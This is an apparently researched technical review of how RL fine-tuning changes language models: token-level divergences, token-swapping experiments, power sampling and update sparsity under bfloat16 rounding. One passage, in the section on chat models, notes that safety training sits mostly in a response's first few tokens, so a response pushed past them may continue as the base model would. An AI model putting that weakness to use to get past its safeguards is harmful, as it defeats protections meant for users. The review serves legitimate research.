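Reasoning terms and common function words often appear where the JS divergence is above 0.1, and digits and operators often appear where it is below 0.01. But the word alone doesn't reliably predict the divergence. For example, "the" is among the most frequent words at high-divergence positions, even though the divergence is small at most of its occurrences.

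Even where the JS was above 0.1, RL mostly shifted probability among tokens that were already likely under the base model. The RL model's most probable token was among the base model's top three more than 80 per cent of the time under DAPO and more than 90 per cent under SimpleRL. In about 30 per cent of cases it was already the base model's top token, and RL had only raised its probability. About 5 per cent of the RL model's top tokens had a base probability below 0.01 under DAPO, and almost none did under SimpleRL. Such large changes in rank are rare but can add a lot of KL, as the last row of the table shows, and the team suggests that they may contribute to the stronger model's better reasoning.

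The team also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 42,000 examples distilled from DeepSeek-R1. This supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed the model's predictions at many more positions than RL did, and the divergence from the base model stayed higher throughout the response. SFT also promoted unlikely tokens more often. In a separate comparison, the team found that RL changed the weights less overall than SFT did. Part of the difference may come from the source of the training data, since SFT trained Qwen to imitate another model's text at every token, while RL trains on the model's own text.

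### Swapping tokens between the models

A small change in probabilities could be irrelevant to accuracy, or it could be the whole source of it. To find out, the Qwen team let one model write a response and had the other supply the next token wherever the JS between them passed a threshold. They ran this in both directions and counted only swaps that changed the token. On AIME 2024, these were the numbers of changed tokens at which accuracy roughly reached the other model's level:

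| RL model | Swap | Tokens changed per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | RL tokens into base text | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | base tokens into RL text | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | RL tokens into base text | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | base tokens into RL text | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Accuracy rose or fell steadily as the number of swaps grew. The exact percentages depend partly on the threshold, which ranged from 0.03 to 0.1 in these experiments and on AIME 2025.

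Changing only 13 tokens per response raised the base model's score on AIME 2025 from 5.3 per cent to over 14 per cent, compared with 12.7 per cent for the SimpleRL model. The team notes that this hybrid can beat the RL model, but the test has only 30 problems, so the difference is less than half a problem.

Putting RL tokens into base text gives stronger evidence than putting base tokens into RL text. It is easier to spoil a sound argument than to repair a bad one, so base tokens may lower accuracy partly by disrupting the RL model's reasoning. The base tokens were mostly reasonable in context, which suggests they did not simply corrupt the text, but even a reasonable token can interrupt an argument.

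### The opening word and the later choices

In October 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues separated the effect of the first word from that of later tokens in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They removed duplicates of the 2022 and 2023 AIME problems from the training set, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, again without SFT, and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. RL raised pass@1, the average accuracy of a single attempt, from 10.00 to 19.32 per cent.

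Some of the improvement during training came from more responses ending with a valid final answer. The share of training responses without one fell from 41 per cent to 3 per cent, while the median length grew from 521 to 3,917 tokens.

The swapping rule needs no threshold. At each position, it compares the two models' most probable next tokens given the same text. If the tokens match, the base model samples as usual. If they differ, the rule uses the RL model's token. Such swaps occurred at about 4 per cent of positions and raised pass@1 to 18.44 per cent, recovering 90.5 per cent of the gain from RL (95 per cent interval: 77 to 109 per cent). On MATH-500, a set of 500 easier problems, the same rule recovered all of the gain for this model and 87 to 89 per cent for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B.

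Every hybrid response to the AIME problems began with "Alright", the RL model's habitual opening. Zhang and colleagues therefore forced the base model to start with that word and left it alone afterwards. In a further test they kept the opening and, at each later disagreement, inserted the base model's own most probable token:

| Addition to the base model | pass@1 | Share of the RL gain |
|---|---|---|
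| None | 10.00% | 0% |
| "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% |
| "Alright", then the base model's top token at disagreements | 14.74% | 51% |
| "Alright", then the RL model's top token at disagreements | 18.44% | 90.5% |
| Full RL model | 19.32% | 100% |

Forcing one word appears to recover a third of the benefit of 460 training steps. This estimate is rough, because forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.61 per cent, half as much improvement, and the base model's score varied between about 8.2 and 10.3 per cent from run to run.

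"Alright" may also help simply by making the model start an answer. In 43 per cent of the hybrid responses, it replaced the token "Assistant", with which the base model would have continued the chat template. Forcing any sensible first word might fix some of those responses, but Zhang and colleagues did not report testing other words.

The later tokens contributed more, adding 5.2 percentage points (interval 3.1 to 7.6) after the same opening. Using the base model's top token at the same positions gave only 1.5 of those points, so most of the benefit came from the RL model's specific tokens.

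Few of these choices look like reasoning. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful hybrid responses to problems the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Three quarters of the replacements that changed the text were ordinary rewordings. Pause words such as "Wait", the prefix "Re" (as in "Re-examining") and the opening word together made up under 3 per cent.

Inserting pause words by rule made the base model worse. A rule that forced "Wait" where the base model began a new section after a formula cut pass@1 to 4.48 per cent. Another rule forced "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most probable tokens, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. The RL model writes "Wait" nearly six times per response and benefits, so how often the word appears does not explain why it helps.

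The positions where the RL model differs strongly from the base model are easier to predict than the tokens it chooses there. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on features such as the base model's uncertainty at each position. Given one position where the models differed strongly and one where they did not, the classifier ranked the two correctly 97 to 98 per cent of the time. But knowing where to intervene did not help without the RL model's choice of token.

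### Power sampling

One interpretation of these results is that RL only "sharpens" the base model, making its likely responses even more likely. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, built a sampler that sharpens the base model without training. They raise the probability of every complete response to a power α and renormalise. At α = 4, their usual setting, a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable as the other.

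Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens each next-token choice separately. Suppose a model can give three responses: one that begins with A and has a probability of 0.4, and two that begin with B and have a probability of 0.3 each. Low-temperature sampling with a power of 4 raises the first-token probabilities, 0.4 and 0.6, to the fourth power, and so picks B 84 per cent of the time. Power sampling applies the same power to complete responses. A gets 0.4⁴, or 0.0256, and B gets 0.3⁴ twice, or 0.0162 in total, so it picks A 61 per cent of the time. Power sampling can therefore favour an opening with one likely continuation over an opening with many less likely ones.

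Renormalising over every possible response is impossible, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution by repeated rewriting. Their sampler adds a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps either the old or the new version, with odds that depend on how probable each is under the base model. It makes ten such attempts before adding the next block. On MATH500, the same 500-problem set, they estimate that this takes nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

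Power sampling brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B close to its accuracy after RL. The model solved 49.6 per cent of the MATH500 problems with ordinary sampling, 69.0 per cent at low temperature and 74.8 per cent with power sampling, compared with 78.5 per cent after GRPO. Low temperature alone therefore achieved two thirds of GRPO's gain over ordinary sampling, and power sampling achieved 87 per cent of it. On a set of programming problems, power sampling beat the GRPO model, which had trained only on mathematics.

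Zhang and colleagues got much less from power sampling. On MATH-500, it recovered between 18 and 27 per cent of the RL gain for their three models. On the 120 AIME problems, it brought no consistent gain. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged about 10.9 per cent on them with power sampling, 9.9 per cent with ordinary sampling and 11.7 per cent when it always took the most probable token.

Part of the disagreement comes from the baseline. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary sampling used a temperature of 0.6, which already includes some sharpening, while Karan and Du's base scores included none. But even starting from Karan and Du's low-temperature score, their sampler closed 61 per cent of the remaining gap to GRPO.

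Response length probably matters too. Karan and Du allowed 3,072 tokens, and their responses averaged 679. Zhang and colleagues allowed 8,192 but kept 16 blocks and ten rewrites per block, so each block grew from 192 to 512 tokens with no extra rewriting. The sampler may therefore have ended further from its target distribution. On AIME, the share of its responses that ended in repetition also nearly doubled, from 6.7 to 13.1 per cent. Repeated text is easy to predict, so a search for probable text can drift towards it.

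The AIME result shows that this sampler does not reproduce what RL did at this budget. It does not show whether an exact sample from the sharpened distribution would do better.

### Accuracy over many attempts

RL often makes a model's responses more alike. Over 16 attempts at a problem, Qwen3-4B-Base produced 15.6 different openings on average, the RL model 3.2 and the hybrid 9.7. Similar responses tend to fail on the same problems, so the RL model loses some of its advantage when it gets many attempts.

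With 256 attempts per problem, the hybrid solved 67.5 per cent of the AIME problems at least once, the RL model 61.4 per cent and the base model 61.6 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the hybrid's lead over the RL model is 0.8 to 11.0 points. The interval for its lead over the base model includes zero, so these results are not enough to settle the dispute over whether RL extends the set of problems a model can solve.

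Zhang and colleagues tested whether alternating between the models would work as well as the hybrid. The RL model wrote 92 per cent of the responses and the base model wrote the rest. This mix matched the hybrid's pass@1 but solved only 61.45 per cent of the problems in 256 attempts each. Combining the models within each response therefore kept some variety that switching between whole responses did not. However, the hybrid takes more compute, because both models run at every token.

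### Why a few tokens can redirect a response

A swapped token becomes part of the context for every later token, so it can also affect the tokens that the base model generates itself. The base model's responses to the AIME problems averaged 3,248 tokens. When 4 per cent of the tokens came from the RL model and the base model generated the rest, the average rose to 6,217, close to the RL model's 6,504.

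One AIME problem asks for the number of pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The equation splits into two families of solutions, with 51 and 67 pairs. The base model never reached the right answer in 16 attempts. One hybrid response added the two counts to get 118. The base model's most probable next token was the mark that opens a new section, but the RL model's token was "Wait". The base model then wrote most of the check that followed, found that (0, 0) belongs to both families, and gave the correct answer, 117. The RL model supplied 84 of the response's 2,085 tokens.

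The same replacement can also fail to produce a correct answer. In a problem about a rhombus on a hyperbola, the response correctly questioned an assumption after "Wait" but then used it anyway and gave the wrong answer.

Small improvements in many places can also multiply. Suppose a solution has 40 points at which one wrong choice ruins it, and the base model chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time at each. It then has a 1.5 per cent chance (0.9⁴⁰) of getting all 40 right. If RL raises each choice to 99 per cent, the chance becomes 67 per cent. The KL(trained‖base) is 0.07 nats at each point and 2.9 nats in total, which averages 0.003 nats per token over a 1,000-token response. In practice a model can notice and correct its errors, but the example shows how a tiny average change can accompany a large change in accuracy.

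Even at 4 per cent, the hybrid responses contained about 250 replacements each. The RL model also had to read the entire response to supply them, so the experiment does not show that a 4 per cent change to the base model would be enough.

### The earlier evidence from chat models

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues had found a similar pattern in chat models in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023). They compared Meta's Llama-2-7b with its chat version on 1,000 prompts. The chat model wrote each response by taking its most probable token at every step. The researchers then looked up each token's rank in the base model's predictions for the same context.

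The chat model's token was also the base model's first choice at 77.7 per cent of positions, and one of its top three at 92.2 per cent. Lin and colleagues called positions where it fell outside the top three "shifted". Across three pairs of base and chat models, they reported that 5 to 7 per cent of positions were shifted, slightly below the 7.8 per cent implied by the top-three average.

Many of the shifted tokens, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", set the tone or structure of a response, or belonged to refusals and safety warnings. Factual words were mostly unshifted. In an example about dog breeds, once the response had opened in the chat model's style, the base model's own first choice for the answer was "Chihuahua". Forcing "Alright" on Qwen works similarly, by giving the base model a beginning it can continue well.

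The KL between the models also fell as the response went on, and towards the end the base model gave the chat model's tokens a probability close to 1. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reported the same pattern for safety training, with most of the KL between the chat model and its base in the first few tokens. If an attacker gets a response past those tokens, the model may continue it much as the base model would.

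Reasoning RL also makes its largest average changes at the opening of a response, but the swapping experiments show that its later changes matter more for accuracy. Lin and colleagues did not run an equivalent experiment on their chat models, but they showed that a base model with a system prompt and three example answers could come close to some chat models in quality, which suggests that much of the difference was in style.

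The top token changed at 22 per cent of positions in the Llama-2 comparison, which covers SFT and RLHF together. It changed at 4 per cent in Zhang and colleagues' Qwen experiment, which measures RL alone, from the base model, so the two figures are not directly comparable as measures of RL's effect. Two of Lin and colleagues' three chat models had only SFT, and their shifted shares were similar to that of the RLHF model, so the data do not isolate what RLHF added.

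The texts also differ, since a chat reply can be worded more freely than a page of algebra. Lin and colleagues measured on text the chat model had written, while Zhang and colleagues used text written mostly by the base model. The models come from different generations too, and Qwen's pretraining may have included text that resembles the responses RL later rewards. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* traces the "Alright" opening to such text.

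Finally, Lin and colleagues count changes in a token's rank, while the Qwen team measures changes in probability. If a token's probability falls from 0.51 to 0.49 in a choice between two tokens, it loses first place but the JS divergence is only 0.0002, so only Lin and colleagues would count a change. If its probability rises from 0.51 to 0.99, it keeps first place but the JS divergence is 0.19, and only the Qwen team would count a change. A fair test would train one base model both ways and measure both results with the same method.

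### The total for a whole response

The figures for chat RLHF from 2020 to 2022 were totals over a response, such as 14 and 18 nats for the summarisation models. Neither *Sparse but Critical* nor Zhang and colleagues give such a total for a reasoning run.

The token-swapping counts give a rough lower bound on the KL per response. When the Qwen team put base tokens into the DAPO model's responses to AIME 2024, each response had about 258 positions with a JS above 0.06. At any position, the KLs in the two directions add up to at least four times the JS. The two directions therefore total at least 62 nats, an average of 31 per direction, over responses of about 1,700 tokens. The true value could be far higher, because the bound ignores all other positions and assumes a JS of only 0.06 at the ones it counts. It also applies to the truncated token distributions used for sampling, and to text that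 the base model had partly altered.

Even 31 nats would exceed the summarisation model's 18 nats. But those 18 nats were summed over at most 48 tokens, and the summarisation model started from an SFT checkpoint, while the DAPO model started from its base model.

The gain in accuracy alone needs much less movement. Raising the share of correct answers from 8.2 to 44.8 per cent, as DAPO did, requires a KL(trained‖base) of at least 0.48 nats per response, the KL between two biased coins with those probabilities. The rest of the distance comes from changes in how the model reached its answers, including changes of wording that may not affect whether the answer is right.

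## The share of parameters changed in released models

KL divergence depends on the prompts and on how the models sample their responses. Comparing weights avoids both dependencies, because it only requires subtracting one released checkpoint from the other. The simplest summary of the difference is the share of parameters that training left unchanged. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that this share was 68.5 to 96 per cent for RL and preference tuning, but only 6 to 15 per cent for SFT. They concluded that RL changes only a small subnetwork. Later studies attribute the unchanged weights largely to rounding.

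### Counting unchanged parameters

This share is the update sparsity. A sparse update does not make the model itself sparse, because unchanged parameters keep their old values and do not become zero. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two values as equal if they differed by at most 10⁻⁵, to allow for the limited precision of bfloat16, the 16-bit number format of their checkpoints. An appendix repeats most of the counts with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸, which is close to exact equality. Each row below compares a model with the checkpoint from which that stage of training began:

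| Model | Training | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁵ | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | DPO for chat | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Tülu 3 70B | DPO for chat | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | GRPO for reasoning | 86.0% | not reported |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO for mathematics | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME for reasoning | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO for mathematics | 80.8% | 52.5% |

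PRIME is an RL method that adds a learned score for the intermediate steps of a solution.

One of the two chat models changed a larger share of its parameters than R1-Zero, and the other changed a smaller share. The chat models were trained with the same method, yet their shares differ by 14 percentage points, three times the gap between the 8B model and R1-Zero. The table therefore provides no evidence that chat tuning changes fewer weights than reasoning RL does.

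Some of the figures depend heavily on the tolerance. Under the stricter rule, the figure for Math-Shepherd falls by 28 percentage points, and the figure for an earlier Eurus model, trained with a preference method called KTO, falls from 96.0 to 71.8 per cent. The figure for DeepSeekMath hardly changes.

R1-Zero's figure attracted attention because DeepSeek trained the model for more than 20 times as many training steps as the PRIME run. In the PRIME run, the unchanged share fell at first and then levelled off at about 80 per cent. Mukherjee and colleagues inferred that longer training has less and less effect on this share. But the R1-Zero comparison is weak support for this, because DeepSeek distributes both R1-Zero and its base model in an 8-bit format, in which the gaps between values are about 16 times as wide as in bfloat16. Converting the weights to bfloat16 cannot restore small changes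 that the 8-bit rounding removed.

The KL penalty does not explain why so many parameters stay unchanged. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, 69.8 per cent of the parameters stayed the same with the penalty and 68.8 per cent without it. SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own correct answers also left most of that model's parameters (91.2 per cent) unchanged. The researchers concluded that the main cause is training on text close to what the model already writes, whatever the algorithm.

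Their contrasting case is doubtful. They report that only 7.7 per cent of parameters were unchanged in Zephyr-7B, a chat model they describe as trained with DPO on unfamiliar data. Shiromani found that 26 per cent of Zephyr's weights were bit-for-bit identical to those of its SFT checkpoint. Counting weights as unchanged within a tolerance can only raise that share, so the two studies must have compared different pairs of checkpoints. If the 7.7 per cent figure was measured from a checkpoint before SFT, it includes the changes made by SFT.

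### Retraining only the changed parameters

The changed parameters were spread fairly evenly over the layers and weight matrices, except in the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network. The weights in those layers hardly changed.

The updates also had nearly full rank. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. In a rank-one update to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, every row is a multiple of the same row, so 8,192 numbers can describe a change to all 16.8 million entries. LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains few parameters, restricts updates to a low rank. In four models trained with DPO, KTO, GRPO and PRIME, Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates had an average rank above 99 per cent of the maximum. Although RL had changed only a minority of the entries, a low-rank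 update could not have reproduced the change exactly.

It is not very surprising that a sparse update to a weight matrix has full rank. A diagonal matrix of the same size has full rank with only 0.02 per cent of its entries nonzero. Rank also counts every independent direction equally, however small, so rounding errors alone can raise it. Full rank does not distinguish RL from SFT either, since Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found full-rank updates with every training algorithm they tried.

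To test whether training only the parameters that change is enough, Mukherjee and colleagues trained all of a model's parameters and recorded which ones changed. They then repeated the training from the same starting checkpoint, with the same data and settings, but set the gradients of the parameters that had not changed to zero. With DPO, the restricted run averaged 41.9 per cent on five tests, compared with 40.3 per cent for the full run. With PRIME, the restricted run scored 72.2 per cent on MATH500, compared with 69.8 per cent for the full run.

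The two runs also agreed to within 10⁻⁵ on 94.0 per cent of parameters with DPO and 90.5 per cent with PRIME. All parameters agreed to within 10⁻⁴, and the researchers describe the models as nearly identical.

These percentages overstate the match, because the frozen parameters were certain to agree. If the full DPO run left about 81 per cent of parameters unchanged, as in the released Tülu model, then only about two thirds of the parameters that moved ended up at the same value in both runs. The looser tolerance is also larger than most of the changes. Shiromani's figures for the released Tülu 3 8B model imply that DPO typically changed a weight of 0.02 by about 0.00002, so most of the starting checkpoint's weights would probably also match the fully trained model's within that tolerance.

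The experiment shows that the frozen parameters did not have to change. It does not directly save computation, because identifying those parameters first required the full run.

Mukherjee and colleagues also compared two DPO runs with different random seeds. About 60 per cent of the parameters that changed in one run changed in the other too, against 37 per cent expected by chance. They suggested that the pretrained model contains a partly reusable subnetwork that RL tends to update.

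### How bfloat16 loses small updates

bfloat16 uses one bit for a number's sign, eight for its power of two and seven for its remaining digits. Seven bits allow 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. Between 1/64 (0.0156) and 1/32 (0.0313), neighbouring values are therefore about 0.00012 apart.

In bfloat16, the next value above 0.02002 is 0.02014. If a weight is 0.02002 and the optimiser adds 0.000001, the result rounds back to 0.02002. A program that keeps its weights only in bfloat16 loses that step, and the weight would be unchanged even after a million such steps.

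Most large training runs avoid this with mixed precision. The optimiser updates a master copy of the weights in float32, a 32-bit format with much finer spacing, and the model computes with a bfloat16 copy. The small steps accumulate in the master copy. After about 60 steps in the same direction, the master value passes the halfway point between 0.02002 and 0.02014, and the bfloat16 copy rounds to the higher value. If the steps go in random directions, they partly cancel, and a typical weight needs about 3,700 of them to move as far.

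The spacing grows with the size of the weight:

| Weight | Spacing of bfloat16 values | Steps of 10⁻⁶ in one direction before the bfloat16 value changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.0039 | about 2,000 |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | about 60 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000076 | 4 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0000005 | 1 |

A change generally appears in the bfloat16 copy once it exceeds about 0.2 to 0.4 per cent of the weight's value. For a model with a float32 master copy, update sparsity is therefore roughly the share of weights that moved by less than that percentage.

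Rounding could account for two of the earlier findings. Normalisation weights are usually much larger than other weights, so they need larger updates before their rounded values change. Two runs from the same checkpoint start with the same small weights, whose rounded values change most easily. The parameters changed in each run would therefore overlap more than expected by chance, even if the underlying updates were otherwise unrelated.

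The fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁵ can also hide real changes in small weights. Above about 0.002, neighbouring bfloat16 values are more than 10⁻⁵ apart, so the tolerance makes no difference. Below that, *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002, which the rule counts as unchanged. The paper also warns of the opposite error, where an unchanged weight is counted as changed, but its example uses numbers that bfloat16 cannot represent. That error cannot arise between two bfloat16 checkpoints, so the tolerance can only inflate the unchanged share.

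### The same training at different precision

Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their bfloat16 training in float32. The float32 models performed identically to the bfloat16 ones, but their updates were no longer sparse. RL therefore does not depend on changing only a subnetwork, and the changes that bfloat16 had removed were not needed for the same performance.

Rounding weights when a model is saved can be enough to produce the share of unchanged weights seen in a released model. Shiromani repeated the published DPO recipe for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model twice, with float32 master weights. Once the final weights were rounded to bfloat16, 47.8 per cent in one run and 47.9 per cent in the other were identical to their starting values, compared with 47.9 per cent in the released model.

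The effect is more serious without a master copy, because small steps are then lost for good. Shiromani trained Qwen2.5-0.5B for 600 steps with SFT and DPO, on the same chat dataset, and varied the precision and the learning rate. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales each parameter's gradient so that a typical step is about as large as the learning rate. The table gives the share of weights unchanged at the end of one set of runs:

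| Learning rate | SFT, bfloat16 only | DPO, bfloat16 only | SFT or DPO, float32 master copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 99% | 99% | 0% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 90% | 91% | 0% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 36% | 37% | 0% |

In repeat runs at the highest learning rate, the share of parameters changed reached 46 per cent. At the two lower rates, runs with a higher-precision master copy of the weights moved the weights 1.5 to 14 times as far as runs without one. The missing precision had therefore held back the training as well as affecting the count of changed parameters.

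SFT at the lowest learning rate left more weights unchanged than any RL or preference-tuned model that Mukherjee and colleagues examined. Their finding that SFT updates are dense and RL updates are sparse holds for the released models, but a developer can produce either kind of update with SFT by choosing the learning rate and precision.

In large RL runs, the machines that train the model must keep sending new weights to separate machines that generate the responses. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) studied how to reduce this data transfer in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*. They trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters with GRPO on mathematics problems, at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. About 99 per cent of the bfloat16 weights stayed the same from one step to the next. Sending only the changed weights cut the transfer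 for a 7-billion-parameter model from 14 gigabytes to about 140 megabytes.

About 99 per cent of parameters received a non-zero gradient at each step, so zero gradients do not explain the unchanged weights. Mukherjee and colleagues had described 72 per cent of the parameters in their PRIME run as never updated, taking the absence of a visible change to mean a zero gradient. According to Miahi and Belilovsky, almost every parameter receives an update, but the updates accumulate in the master copy and change the visible weight only when their sum crosses a rounding boundary. A run can therefore leave 99 per cent of weights unchanged at each step but far fewer unchanged by the end.

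Miahi and Belilovsky identify the learning rate as the main control on sparsity. Their GRPO runs became unstable above about 5 × 10⁻⁶, and RL generally uses lower rates than SFT. Lower rates mean smaller steps, which alone should leave more weights unchanged in RL models.

### Whether RL favours certain weights

Zhu and colleagues agree that rounding amplifies the sparsity, but they argue that it also reflects a real bias. They first recounted the unchanged weights with a relative tolerance of 0.1 per cent, which amounts to exact equality because any two different bfloat16 values are further apart than that. In their set of newer models, reasoning RL left 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged, while SFT left 0.6 to 18.8 per cent unchanged. The fairest comparison is between two models that other researchers trained from Qwen3-14B-Base, one with SFT and one with RL, with similar results in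 mathematics. SFT left 18.8 per cent of the weights unchanged and RL left 68.3 per cent.

Their explanation has three parts, which they call gates. The first is a limit on each step. For a small weight change Δ, the KL between the model before and after is approximately

KL ≈ ½ · ΔᵀFΔ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the outputs are to each combination of weight changes. If a step produces a KL of at most K, and the sensitivity along the update is at least μ, the size of Δ is at most about √(2K/μ). RL reweights the model's own responses, so K should be small, and clipping limits it even without a KL penalty.

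The second gate is the structure of the pretrained weights. Each weight matrix has a few principal directions in which it acts most strongly. According to Zhu and colleagues, RL's small steps tend to follow other directions, to which the outputs are less sensitive. The third gate is bfloat16 rounding, which removes the smallest changes, so the changes that remain visible are mostly in the positions that RL tends to update.

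The first gate limits the change in one step, but little can be concluded from it about the change over thousands of steps. The limit is also loose wherever μ is small, and a network has many directions in which a large weight change barely affects the outputs.

Several findings support the second gate, though rounding complicates most of them. Five RL runs from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, on different data, changed many of the same positions. In one layer, the positions changed by both runs in a pair made up 55 to 60 per cent of those changed by either, compared with 37 to 47 per cent expected by chance. The changed positions also included more small weights than expected by chance, and fewer principal weights, which are the largest entries in a simplified version of the matrix. But rounding could contribute to this pattern, because changes to small weights are more likely to show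 up in bfloat16, and principal weights tend to be large.

Zhu and colleagues also rotated or shuffled parts of two layers in Qwen3-4B-Base without changing the network's outputs. After RL, the overlap between the weights changed in this run and those changed in an ordinary run fell to chance in those layers and stayed high in the others. They regard this as causal evidence that the structure of the weights steers the updates. But rotating and shuffling also move the small weights, so rounding alone should produce the same result.

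In a better test, which does not rely on counting changed weights, the researchers restricted RL to the principal half of the weights or to other subsets. Training only the principal half moved the model away from its starting point most slowly and gave poor accuracy. Training the non-principal and small weights, about 70 per cent of the total, came close to full training. These results support a real difference between the two groups, although changes to large weights also take longer to reach the bfloat16 copy that the model computes with.

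Zhu and colleagues argue that precision cannot be the whole explanation because their training software accumulates updates in float32. The OLMo 2 runs had float32 master weights too, and rounding the final weights still left nearly half of them unchanged.

A rough calculation gives the sparsity to expect from rounding with no bias at all. Suppose the weights and the changes both follow normal distributions centred on zero, and the changes are independent of the weights. The share of weights that move by less than a fraction t of their own value is then

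(2/π) · arctan(t/d),

where d is the relative displacement, the size of the whole change divided by the size of the weights. Rounding makes t about 0.0028 on average. For SFT in Olmo-3-7B, d is about 0.15 and the formula predicts that 1 per cent of weights stay the same, which is also what Shiromani measured. For DPO in the chat version of the model, d is about 0.0009. The formula predicts 80 per cent, and the measured share is 67 per cent.

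Random changes of the same overall size would therefore leave at least as many weights unchanged as DPO did, so a large share of unchanged weights is not evidence that training selected a subnetwork. The positions of the changes may still be biased, but researchers have to show that separately.

According to Shiromani, *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (2026), a follow-up by Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, explains the sparsity by how sensitive the outputs are to each weight. Shiromani's own runs are a reason to check the training precision before accepting this explanation. At low learning rates, training in bfloat16 alone concentrated the changes on the most sensitive weights, but training with a float32 master copy did not.

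### Chat and reasoning models on the same count

The fairest available comparison uses successive stages of the same released pipelines. Shiromani counted the weights that were bit-identical before and after each stage:

| Pipeline | Unchanged by DPO | Unchanged by the reasoning RL that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B Instruct | 67% | 61% |
| Olmo-3-7B Think | 79% | 68% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 76% | 79% |
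| OLMo 2 1B | 48% | 60% |

DPO changed fewer weights than reasoning RL in the two Olmo-3 pipelines and more in the other two. Five RL-Zero runs from the Olmo-3 base model left between 53 and 72 per cent of weights unchanged, so the training data and settings of a reasoning run can affect how many weights change more than the choice between DPO and RL does.

The share of parameters left unchanged is much more closely related to the overall size of the weight change than to the kind of training. Across the nine DPO and RL stages of Olmo-3-7B, a larger relative displacement always came with a smaller unchanged share, which fell from 79 per cent at a displacement of 0.04 per cent to 53 per cent at 0.15 per cent. One DPO stage and one RL-Zero run each moved the weights by about 0.09 per cent, and both left 67 per cent of them unchanged.

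That size depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the precision, and released models rarely match on any of these. The OLMo 2 DPO recipe ran for 2,955 steps at a peak learning rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. Mukherjee and colleagues used a fifth of that rate when they trained Tülu 3 8B with DPO. R1-Zero trained for more than 10,000 steps. The difference between 81.4 per cent for the chat model and 86.0 per cent for R1-Zero could come from any of these settings or from the 8-bit storage.

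None of these counts covers chat RLHF. Miahi and Belilovsky cite the earlier results as evidence about RLHF with PPO, but the model, Math-Shepherd, was trained on mathematics. Zhu and colleagues found the same small, off-principal changes in two models that they label RLHF, trained with DPO and SimPO, a related preference method. Those results suggest that preference tuning and reasoning RL change the weights in similar ways, but they do not include a chat model that learned from a reward model's scores of its own responses.

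A controlled experiment would start both kinds of RL from one checkpoint, with the same learning rate, number of steps and float32 weights. But at that precision nearly every weight would change in both runs, so the researchers would have to compare how far the weights had moved instead of counting how many had changed.

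## Weight change and its effect in the Olmo and Tülu models

The number of weights that changed does not measure how far they moved or how much the model's outputs changed as a result. To measure both for one stage of training, researchers need the checkpoints from just before and just after it, but many developers publish only a base model and a finished one. The Allen Institute for AI publishes a checkpoint after every stage of its Olmo and Tülu pipelines, so researchers can compare preference tuning and reasoning RL with the same measurements.

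Shiromani made that comparison in a single-author preprint of October 2026, using two measures. Relative displacement is how far the weights moved, and leverage is how much more that move changed the outputs than a random move of the same size. Both use the norm, the square root of the sum of the squares, to measure size.

### From weights to outputs

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and a token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. A small weight change adds some amount δ to each score. A token's probability then goes from p to q = p · exp(δ)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(δ) under the old probabilities. Since log(q/p) = δ − log Z,

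KL(q‖p) = (average of δ under q) − log Z.

When every δ is small, the first term is roughly the mean of δ under p plus its variance, and log Z is roughly the same mean plus half the variance. The means cancel, leaving

KL(q‖p) ≈ ½ · Var(δ).

The KL therefore depends on how unevenly the scores moved. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities as they were.

If tokens A and B each have a probability of 0.5 and a weight change raises only A's score, by 0.04, the variance of the score change is 0.0004. The formula estimates the KL as half the variance, or 0.0002 nats, which matches the exact value for raising A's probability from 0.50 to 0.51. For a rise from 0.5 to 0.9, the formula gives 0.60 nats, while the true value is 0.37, so it works only for small changes.

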